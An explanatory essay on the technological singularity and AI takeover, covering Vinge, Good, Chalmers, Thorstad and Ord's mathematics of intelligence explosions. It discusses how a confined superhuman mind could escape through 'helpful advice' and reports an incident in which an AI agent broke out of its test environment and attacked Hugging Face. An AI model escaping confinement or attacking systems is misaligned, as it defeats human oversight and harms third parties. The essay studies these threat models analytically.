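# The Technological Singularity and Machine Takeover: How Human Dominance Might End, How Fast, and What Would Become of the Earth

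## What "singularity" means when people discuss a machine takeover

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines more capable than humans drive change and older ways of understanding human affairs stop working. People who worry about a machine takeover often use the word for three separate developments as if they were one event: machines surpass their makers, seize control and spread over the planet. Some of these could happen without the others, and they could run at very different speeds.

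### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary for his friend John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human life in its familiar form "could not continue".

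The line is Ulam's summary of a conversation with von Neumann, written after von Neumann's death. The passage does not mention intelligent machines, though many people now read it as a prophecy of superhuman AI. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function behaves extremely wildly, and Ulam does not explain whether he meant it strictly or as a figure of speech. Von Neumann did think about machines that build machines in other work, which he began in the late 1940s, but Ulam does not link the passage to that work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote von Neumann's view that below a critical size an automaton can build only simpler automata, while above it the process "can become explosive".

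The statistician I. J. Good linked machines to runaway change in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; most writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes every human at all intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so the worry about a takeover was present from the start. Yet he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

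Good wrote of an explosion, and in a 1983 essay the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge attached the word "singularity" to the idea. Vinge wrote that history will have reached "a kind of singularity" once humans create intelligences greater than their own. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) treats this essay as the true origin of today's warnings about extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later brought the term to a wide public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

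### Four senses of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite, well-behaved value, as 1/x has none at zero. In a model of growth, it is a date at which some quantity passes every finite value. Suppose the ability of AI systems doubles in one year, doubles again in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The times add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years and the curve has no finite value at the end of them. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date, so plain exponential growth has no singularity of this kind. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, so a model with a singularity must fail by a certain date, and the equation alone can't be used to predict what happens instead.

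In another sense, "singularity" means a limit to prediction. Vinge's 1983 essay described a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". A beginner at chess cannot foresee a grandmaster's next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster. People would be in the same position with a mind far better than theirs at everything. This is a claim about human knowledge rather than speed, so change could be slow and still be unpredictable.

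An intelligence explosion, in Good's sense, is a rapid escalation of AI capability through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement helps produce the next. Zhang and colleagues describe the singularity as the supposed end state, the explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Klainerman points out that AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, but inside a learning framework that humans had designed and that it could not change. Its self-improvement was not recursive, because it got better at chess without getting better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues reserve the label "strong" for systems that improve their own capacity to improve, and in July 2026 they judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached that level.

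The sense of "singularity" closest to a takeover is the end of the human era, because it concerns who shapes history. Vinge's later essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), forecast that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and added that shortly after, "the human era will be ended".

The senses of "singularity" can be held separately, and some conflict. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted the discussion into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, attributes them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, respectively. The strong form of the accelerating-change view holds that technology follows smooth curves that forecasters can extend, as Kurzweil did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already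 here*, gives his dates as about 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for a merger of people and computers. Forecasting events that far ahead conflicts with the Event Horizon claim that prediction fails beyond some point. An intelligence explosion might also end after large but finite gains, without a mathematical singularity. And the human era could end without an explosion, if machines improved steadily until they overtook everyone.

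In discussions of machine takeover, "singularity" is a metaphor taken from black holes. In physics, the singularity lies at the centre of a black hole, and the event horizon is the boundary around it from which nothing returns. Vinge used the comparison to describe a future that is impenetrable to us, and later writers used it to describe a point of no return.

### The claims that it has begun

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", a remark Klainerman dates to February 23, 2025. Sam Altman (2025), who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 10, writing "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In January 2026 Musk said in a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", according to LaPresse (2026), and Electrek (2026) reported that he called 2026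 "the year of the Singularity". But at the end of that month he saw "Just the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, Fortune (2026) reported.

The plainest statements came in July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) dates the episode to July 25. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances. Those advances included an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within a year and a half, Musk had described humanity as at the edge of the singularity, then in it, then in its very early stages, and then in it again.

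Altman's essay never defines "singularity", and its use of the word shows how far the meaning has drifted. Ulam meant the point past which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Altman writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that people in the 2030s "will still love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes". He is careful about the mechanism, though, calling the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and granting that this differs from a system rewriting its own code with no human involved.

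Reporters supplied their own definitions. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in Fortune, defines the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, defines it as the point at which the technology can improve itself. AI could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Some heads of AI laboratories are warier of the word. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

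In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that nobody claiming the singularity had arrived had defined the term, so he tried several definitions himself. He argued that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off, that humans have not merged with computers, and that the future has not become opaque. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he listed ten tasks, taken from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, that an AI equal to the best humans should be able to do. He counted at most two that current systems could do.

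His complaint about definitions is hard to answer. The rest of his argument counts against some meanings of "singularity" but not others. Someone who uses the word to mean only that AI has begun to speed up AI research makes no claim about off switches or brain implants, so Marcus and Altman could both be right. In an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group added another test, under which an AI would have to escape its confinement, set its own goals and sustain itself. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was still pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Jackson's test is close to a test of whether machines have taken over, which is a different question from how capable they are.

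### Takeoff, disempowerment, takeover and extinction

A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. Writers call it fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades. Journalists use the term more loosely. Fortune (2025) described it as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and put Altman in the slow, "or at least, slowish", camp.

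Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the course of events, whether or not it involves a hostile act or deaths. An AI takeover is a narrower case in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and humans can no longer stop them. Extinction is the death of every human being.

A takeoff could happen without disempowerment, since a superintelligence might keep doing what an elected government asks and stop when told to. Disempowerment could also happen without a takeover. For example, a country might give its courts, bank lending and budget to a few hundred separate programs, each of which does the job it was bought for. After a generation, no official understands the whole system well enough to change it, and voters find that elections make no difference. People have lost their influence, even though none of the programs tried to take power. And a takeover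 might not end in extinction. Machines that hold all the power might feed and house eight billion people but give them no say in anything.

A takeover always involves disempowerment, since people who cannot stop the machines have by definition lost control of events. Extinction can happen without either one. For example, a small group of people might use an obedient AI to design a plague that kills everyone, including themselves, without the AI ever holding power.

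### What it would mean for a singularity to cover the Earth

The phrase "a singularity covering the Earth" has no standard technical meaning. The singularity is a point in time, so it cannot literally cover the Earth. People who use the phrase may mean an event whose effects reach everyone, like a world war or a pandemic. Machines housed in a few hundred buildings could have such effects if their decisions changed prices, laws and weapons on every continent.

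Or the speaker may mean machines that spread over the planet, with mines, factories, power plants and data centres replacing fields and forests. Altman's essay describes a mild version of this. People would make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would then dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres. This kind of growth is called an industrial explosion. Altman presents it as a source of wealth and does not discuss where it would stop. Musk used a larger scale in his Moltbook post, where he observed that humanity uses "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun". The Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so even covering the whole planet in perfect solar panels would not capture a full billionth.

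The two readings describe events that could happen separately. A takeover could affect every person alive without changing the landscape, and robots under firm human direction could pave a continent.

### Three speeds

"Sudden" and "gradual" are just as ambiguous, because they can describe at least three things: the growth of machine capability, the transfer of power from humans to machines, and change in the physical world.

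There are good reasons to expect them to differ. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, identifies better software, better chip designs and more chip production as three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. Software has the shortest delays, since each new round requires only training a new model. Chip production has the longest, because somebody has to build the factories. If the software loop alone were strong enough, AI capability could rise sharply while the number of factories barely changed. Axios noted that even a rapid explosion in capability inside the laboratories could take far longer to alter daily life, because companies must reorganise their work and governments must acquire expertise.

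Suppose one laboratory's research system goes from the level of a good graduate student in March to far beyond any living scientist in May. Over the next twenty years, ministries, banks and armies take it on as an adviser and then, office by office, let it make decisions. The first power plant that robots build without human help opens in year eight, and a traveller in year ten sees much the same fields and towns as before. In this case capability rose within weeks, but power took decades to shift, and the land had barely changed after ten years. If the system instead copies itself out of the laboratory in June of the first year and seizes the communications and weapons networks within an afternoon, power changes hands faster than capability grew, though the fields still look the same in July.

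In Altman's "gentle" singularity, AI capability grows quickly, with perhaps a decade of research done in a year or a month, but ordinary life changes fairly slowly. He doesn't say how fast power would pass to machines, because he expects people to remain in charge.

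## Vinge's 1993 essay: superhuman machines end the human era

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a Locus magazine interview with him quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He then wrote a 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni. Vinge lists the column under that date in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calling it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, posted a scan of the page. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the column to January 1993. This is probably a one-digit error, easy to make because Vinge gave a far better-known talk in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA.

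*The Coming Technological Singularity*, the text of that talk, argues that superhuman intelligence will arrive by one route or another, that progress will then accelerate beyond human control, and that nobody will be able to prevent this or confine the resulting intelligence.

### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge described four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to their computers that together they count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain itself. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because it starts with human minds, in which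 the hardest development problems are already solved.

Only the first of these routes produces a machine separate from people, so it is the only one in which machines plainly displace humans. In the others, some humans become part of the superhuman intelligence. Vinge did not find that reassuring. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals that fought to survive.

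Vinge expects a speed-up by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each change has to succeed or fail in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental trials at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans left the other animals. They would also build even more intelligent machines in less time, which is Good's intelligence explosion. The analogy makes a speed-up plausible but doesn't show how large it would be. Mental trials also work only for things the mind already understands fairly well. To learn how a new drug affects people over five years, someone has to give it to people and wait five years.

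Vinge does not commit to a pace for the change. He writes that the old rules would disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and cites Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), in which the major changes take a matter of hours. The story is about engineered cells that become intelligent inside a man's body, so it involves no machines, and as fiction it is not evidence. Elsewhere Vinge expects the event to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution and to surprise even the researchers who set it off.

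Vinge was more precise in comments he added in 2003, which appear in the essay's reprint in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, or roughly two weeks. A "soft takeoff" takes decades, perhaps more than a century. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff but hardly for a hard one, and that the most nightmarish version was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states. He did not say which kind was more likely. Both definitions measure the time until superhuman *control*, which ties the growth of capability to the transfer of power, but he did not argue that the two would happen at the same pace.

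Vinge says almost nothing about machines spreading over the land. He comes closest when he describes a world already full of small embedded computers, in which "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". Machines would then be everywhere from the start, because people had already put them there.

### Why prevention and confinement would fail

Vinge claims that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government on Earth understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else makes them first. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reports in *The Singularity* that cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, reasoned the same way. They agreed that their government would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because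 that would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. This is a strong argument against a ban by one country, but a much weaker one against a ban that rivals have agreed on and can check, because a state that can see its rival complying has less to lose by complying itself. Vinge asserts without argument that such a ban would fail too.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed in 1986 that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or rules and safely examine what they produced. Vinge replied by imagining a prisoner confined to a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have nearly two years to think for each minute that passed for his masters. Vinge argued that within a few years of the prisoner's time, he would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. Vinge assumes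 that the prisoner wants to leave and that some piece of advice would free him, but the example does show how little a human guard could supervise.

Vinge thought that rules built into a machine's mind, like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would fail for a commercial reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted one. This argument depends on how much ability the rules would take away, which Vinge does not estimate. Buyers might accept rules that made a machine 2 percent less useful, but few would accept a loss of half.

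The prisoner is an example of what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind. Vinge suspected that if a dog's mind ran at very high speed, even a thousand years of dog life would not add up to any human insight, unless someone also rewired the mind. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, though the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow. Strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts far faster than speech, and parts of them could merge or copy themselves, so it might make little sense to count them.

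Vinge thinks human extinction is possible but "may not be the scariest possibility", because the new order might keep minds of roughly human level as components, each so devoted to its single task that a person like that today would be put in a mental hospital. In his best case, humans would become their own successors, and those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly and perhaps given the illusion of being in charge.

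### The forecast against the record

Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge, who died in March 2024, still thought that range reasonable in 2003.

As of October 2026, the early bound has held and the late one is a little over four years away. Computers far outplay every human at chess and Go, and AI systems do a growing amount of expert work. But no system has shown that it exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work, and despite Altman's and Musk's announcements, the human era has not ended in any sense that Vinge would have recognised. The thirty-year forecast is difficult to score because "means" is so vague. Today's systems descend from neural networks that already existed in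 2023, so if their successors become superhuman by 2030, Vinge's defenders could fairly say that the means were there on time.

The runaway he described has not clearly begun either. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, counted "exactly zero instances" of it as of November 2025 and reported that systems in self-improvement experiments improved for a cycle or two and then levelled off. Laboratories have since handed more of their research to AI systems, so that conclusion is dated, but Zhang and colleagues reached a similar one in July 2026.

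Vinge also named symptoms to look for beforehand. He expected automation to take over higher and higher jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, until real technological unemployment arrived. Automation does seem to be moving into higher jobs, since programs now write software and draft contracts, which took a trained professional in 1993. Real technological unemployment has not arrived so far. El Louadi, who considers superintelligence a distraction, lists labour displacement among the harms already documented, but his figure of more than 300 million counts jobs at risk, not jobs lost. Vinge also expected radical ideas, including the Singularity, to become commonplace ever faster. He was right about that, as heads of companies now declare the Singularity on podcasts, though its popularity is poor evidence that it is true.

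He also wrote that if there was to be no Singularity, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the design work. Instead, transistor counts kept growing, from 3,500 in the best circuits of 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, according to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). However, many forecasters now expect this growth to end within the decade or think it already has.

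Vinge seems to have been wrong about the easiest route to the Singularity. In 1993 he wrote that the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, "may run us into the Singularity before anything else", but so far pure AI has gone much further. He made a better call in his 2003 comments. He gave the difficulty of organising software as the strongest argument against a Singularity, and advised readers to watch whether biological models could be made to work on massively parallel machines. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, which engineers train on thousands of chips at once instead of writing out the rules by hand.

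### Chalmers's reconstruction

Vinge's essay moves quickly from one claim to the next, which makes it hard to say exactly where a sceptic should object. Chalmers put the core of the argument into premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

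1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he commits himself to much less than Vinge did. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. Every line of his argument also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them.

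He offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. The second premise depends on how AI comes about, because some methods of making intelligence can't be extended to make greater intelligence. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but improving how people conceive doesn't make their children geniuses, and a more exact emulation of a brain is still only that brain. A learning algorithm can be extended, since engineers can usually improve it or train it for longer.

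The third premise restates Good's argument with a minimum gain for each generation. The first AI+, AI₁, can design an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least as much as AI₁ exceeded its own makers. AI₂ does the same, and so on up to AI++. This works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th passes a hundred times the starting level. But Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10 percent gain leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level, however many generations followed.

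Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he answers that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing, he suggests, could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. He adds that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a huge gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an explosion, though this falls back on Vinge's weak superhumanity.

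He also says that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, brings an explosion in another only if the two are correlated, and he lists the capacity "to take over the world" among the abilities that might or might not follow. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is motivation, since people or the machines themselves may choose not to build the next generation, but Vinge thought competition made that choice futile.

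### Thorstad's objections, and what can be said in reply

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

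Thorstad argues that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the evidence on research suggests the opposite. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the 1950s a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, and in the 2000s it yielded less than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because firms put far more labour and capital into chip research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms set further limits. Thorstad also cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

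Thorstad's strongest criticism is of the Turing example. The example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of self-improvement. Using it this way also confuses intelligence with design ability. Thorstad notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers.

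The growth objections are less decisive than they look. Progress in chips stayed exponential through an eighteenfold fall in research productivity because the number of researchers kept rising. AI systems that do research can be copied, so they might supply that rising workforce far more cheaply than universities can. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and a general rule that easy discoveries come first can't settle that quantitative question. The bottleneck argument is similarly inconclusive. A tenfold limit rules out a thousandfold speed-up, but it would still let a laboratory do a decade's work in a year.

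The argument from linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points of advantage multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers warned in 2010 that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one. Vinge had joked in 2003 about a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. El Louadi reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending soared, but an exam marked out of 100 leaves less room for gains as scores rise. Anyone who says that intelligence is exploding still has to meet Thorstad's challenge to name a measure on which it explodes and explain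 why that measure matters.

### Which premise carries the weight

A *sudden* end to human dominance depends mainly on the third premise, particularly the proportionality thesis combined with a much stricter reading of "soon after" than Chalmers's decades. The support for it in this literature is thin. Chalmers offers an anecdote about Turing and a plausible guess about breakthroughs. Thorstad has shown that neither supports the thesis very far into a series of increasingly intelligent machines, but he hasn't shown that the series would end early.

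That premise matters much less to whether the human era ends at all. Machines would only need to be better than people at the work that confers power, and that could happen over fifty years. Thorstad recognises that some arguments for catastrophe don't need an explosion, but says they then have to account for the time that slower growth gives rivals and governments to react, and explain believably how less godlike machines would gain control. None of Chalmers's four lines is about control. Vinge passes over this step too. He told Wired in 1995, in a remark archived by Elon University, that once people can make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will soon follow, "And that's it. That's the end of the human era".

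Vinge defends the step with the arguments about competition and confinement. He also says an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But rabbits did not design humans or have any say in what humans would want.

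## When self-improvement gives a mathematical singularity and when it does not

Chalmers's series of ever more intelligent machines could improve without limit or level off after a few steps, depending on how much each machine improves on its maker. The pace also depends on how long each step takes, which Chalmers described only as "soon after". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, works out how these two factors combine and when self-improvement leads to a mathematical singularity, where ability passes every finite value by a definite date. He concludes that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Ability could instead grow faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date.

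### The growth equation and its exponent

Models of self-improvement usually start from one equation, in which A stands for some measure of an AI system's ability and dA/dt for the rate at which A rises:

dA/dt = kAʳ

The constant k sets the pace. The exponent r measures how strongly current ability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, ability makes no difference and A rises in a straight line. If r is ½, A grows with the square of time, so it gains more each year than the year before, but every doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, every doubling takes less time than the last, and the doubling times add up to a finite total.

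The case r = 2 is easy to work out. Rearranging the equation gives dA/A² = k dt, and adding up both sides from a starting level A₀ gives 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, or:

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

The denominator falls to zero at t* = 1/(kA₀), where A has no finite value. If A₀ is 1 and k is ½ per year, the singularity comes after two years, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

For any r above 1, the same method gives t* = 1/[(r − 1)kA₀ʳ⁻¹]. With the same starting level and the same k, the singularity is 20 years away if r is 1.1 and 200 years away if r is 1.01, so a model can have a singularity that is still far off.

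The power Aʳ is a convenient choice, and Ord shows how much depends on it. Let f(A) be any rule that gives a positive speed of progress at every level of ability. Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

There is a singularity if this total is finite. For f(A) = kA² the total is 1/(kA₀), as before. For f(A) = A log A it is infinite, even though A eventually grows faster than any exponential. Under that rule, A always takes the same time to reach its square. If it goes from 10 to 100 in the first period, it reaches 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third, but it remains finite at every date.

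Ord suggests how such a rule might arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity is proportional to log A. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had made the same argument in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Although Kurzweil talked of a singularity, he doubted that a real quantity would approach a vertical asymptote. He found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge, and thought growth proportional to A log A was more plausible.

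### How AI labour raises the exponent

Recent models derive r from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If L is the number of researchers and δ a constant for their productivity, technology improves at the rate:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or waiting for one another. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the percentage growth rate a given staff can achieve falls by 24 percent each time A doubles. With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth would therefore keep slowing.

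AI changes this because it can supply the researchers. Let C be the computing power available for research and let A now be the efficiency of the AI software, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when A doubles. Then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β, and r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. In the example, r is 1.1. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which alone would speed up progress by 41 percent, but new ideas also become harder to find, so the growth rate rises by only about 7 percent.

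Even with a clearly explosive exponent, growth may take a while to speed up noticeably. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same equation with λ − β set to 0.39. At that value, software has to double about 8.5 times, a roughly 360-fold improvement, before its growth rate rises tenfold.

Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, since the researchers increase in number but not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, warns that counting only the total amount of labour could instead overstate the explosion. It would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's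 original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and the same doubt applies to millions of copies of a mediocre AI researcher.

### Improvement comes in rounds

In a differential equation, even the smallest gain in ability speeds up progress at once. Real self-improvement has delays, because an AI system has to design a change, run the training and test the result before a better version can start work on its own successor. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

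A delay before gains feed back can prevent a singularity. Take the rule f(A) = A² and start with A = 1. If every gain feeds back immediately, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the gains feed back only once per unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A always stays finite because it is the sum of a finite number of finite gains. For A to become infinite by a given date, the system would have to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement before then.

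Ord turns this into a theorem. Write Tₙ for the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ for the gain in ability that the round brings. Ability has a singularity if and only if the generation times shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, while the gains add up without limit:

Σ Tₙ < ∞ and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞

Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2 to the power A, then A soon becomes too large to write in ordinary notation, but there is no singularity because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, grows without limit. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, because the shrinking gains still add up without limit and all the rounds together take about a hundred years. The size of the gain per round hardly matters, as long as the gains don't shrink so quickly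 that their total is finite.

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example of self-improvement that leads to a mathematical singularity. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals, a version of Moore's law. Suppose AI researchers running on these computers take over the work of designing faster ones. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next. The doublings after that take half a year, a quarter of a year, and so on. If this continued forever, the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … would add up to four years, and computing speed would pass every finite value by then.

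Moravec later showed that speeds don't need to double each time for a singularity to occur. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit. A thousand rounds would take about 15 years and a million about 29. That pace would still be astonishing, but it would not produce a singularity. The threshold lies only slightly above this linear growth in speed.

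Both results need rounds that become arbitrarily short. Suppose instead that no round of Solomonoff's process can take less than three months, because factories have to make the new chips and engineers have to install them. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, so after 3.75 years the machines are 16 times as fast as at the start, as in the original example. From then on they double every three months, which is exponential growth at 16 times a year. At the four-year mark, where Solomonoff's series gives infinity, the machines are 32 times as fast as at the start.

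A short doubling time does not prove that a singularity is coming. Doubling times can shrink towards zero because each round brings a larger gain, even if every round takes three months. Ord thinks frontier laboratories should perhaps have to report their generation times, especially for the main training runs.

### What might stop the rounds from shrinking

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The feedback loops that improve AI take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold (the program that gives the model tools and instructions) in seconds. A better method for the main training run may take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of gains soon if everything else stayed the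 same.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about shortening training time. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could train a model that needs ten times the work and still finish in a third of the time. They argue that as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero, so the bottleneck would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Strictly speaking, their condition is too weak, since runs that shrink only in proportion to 1/n would fail Ord's test. Ord also reads their argument as describing a limited period, after which runs would reach a minimum length. But runs could shrink from two months to two days long before reaching that minimum.

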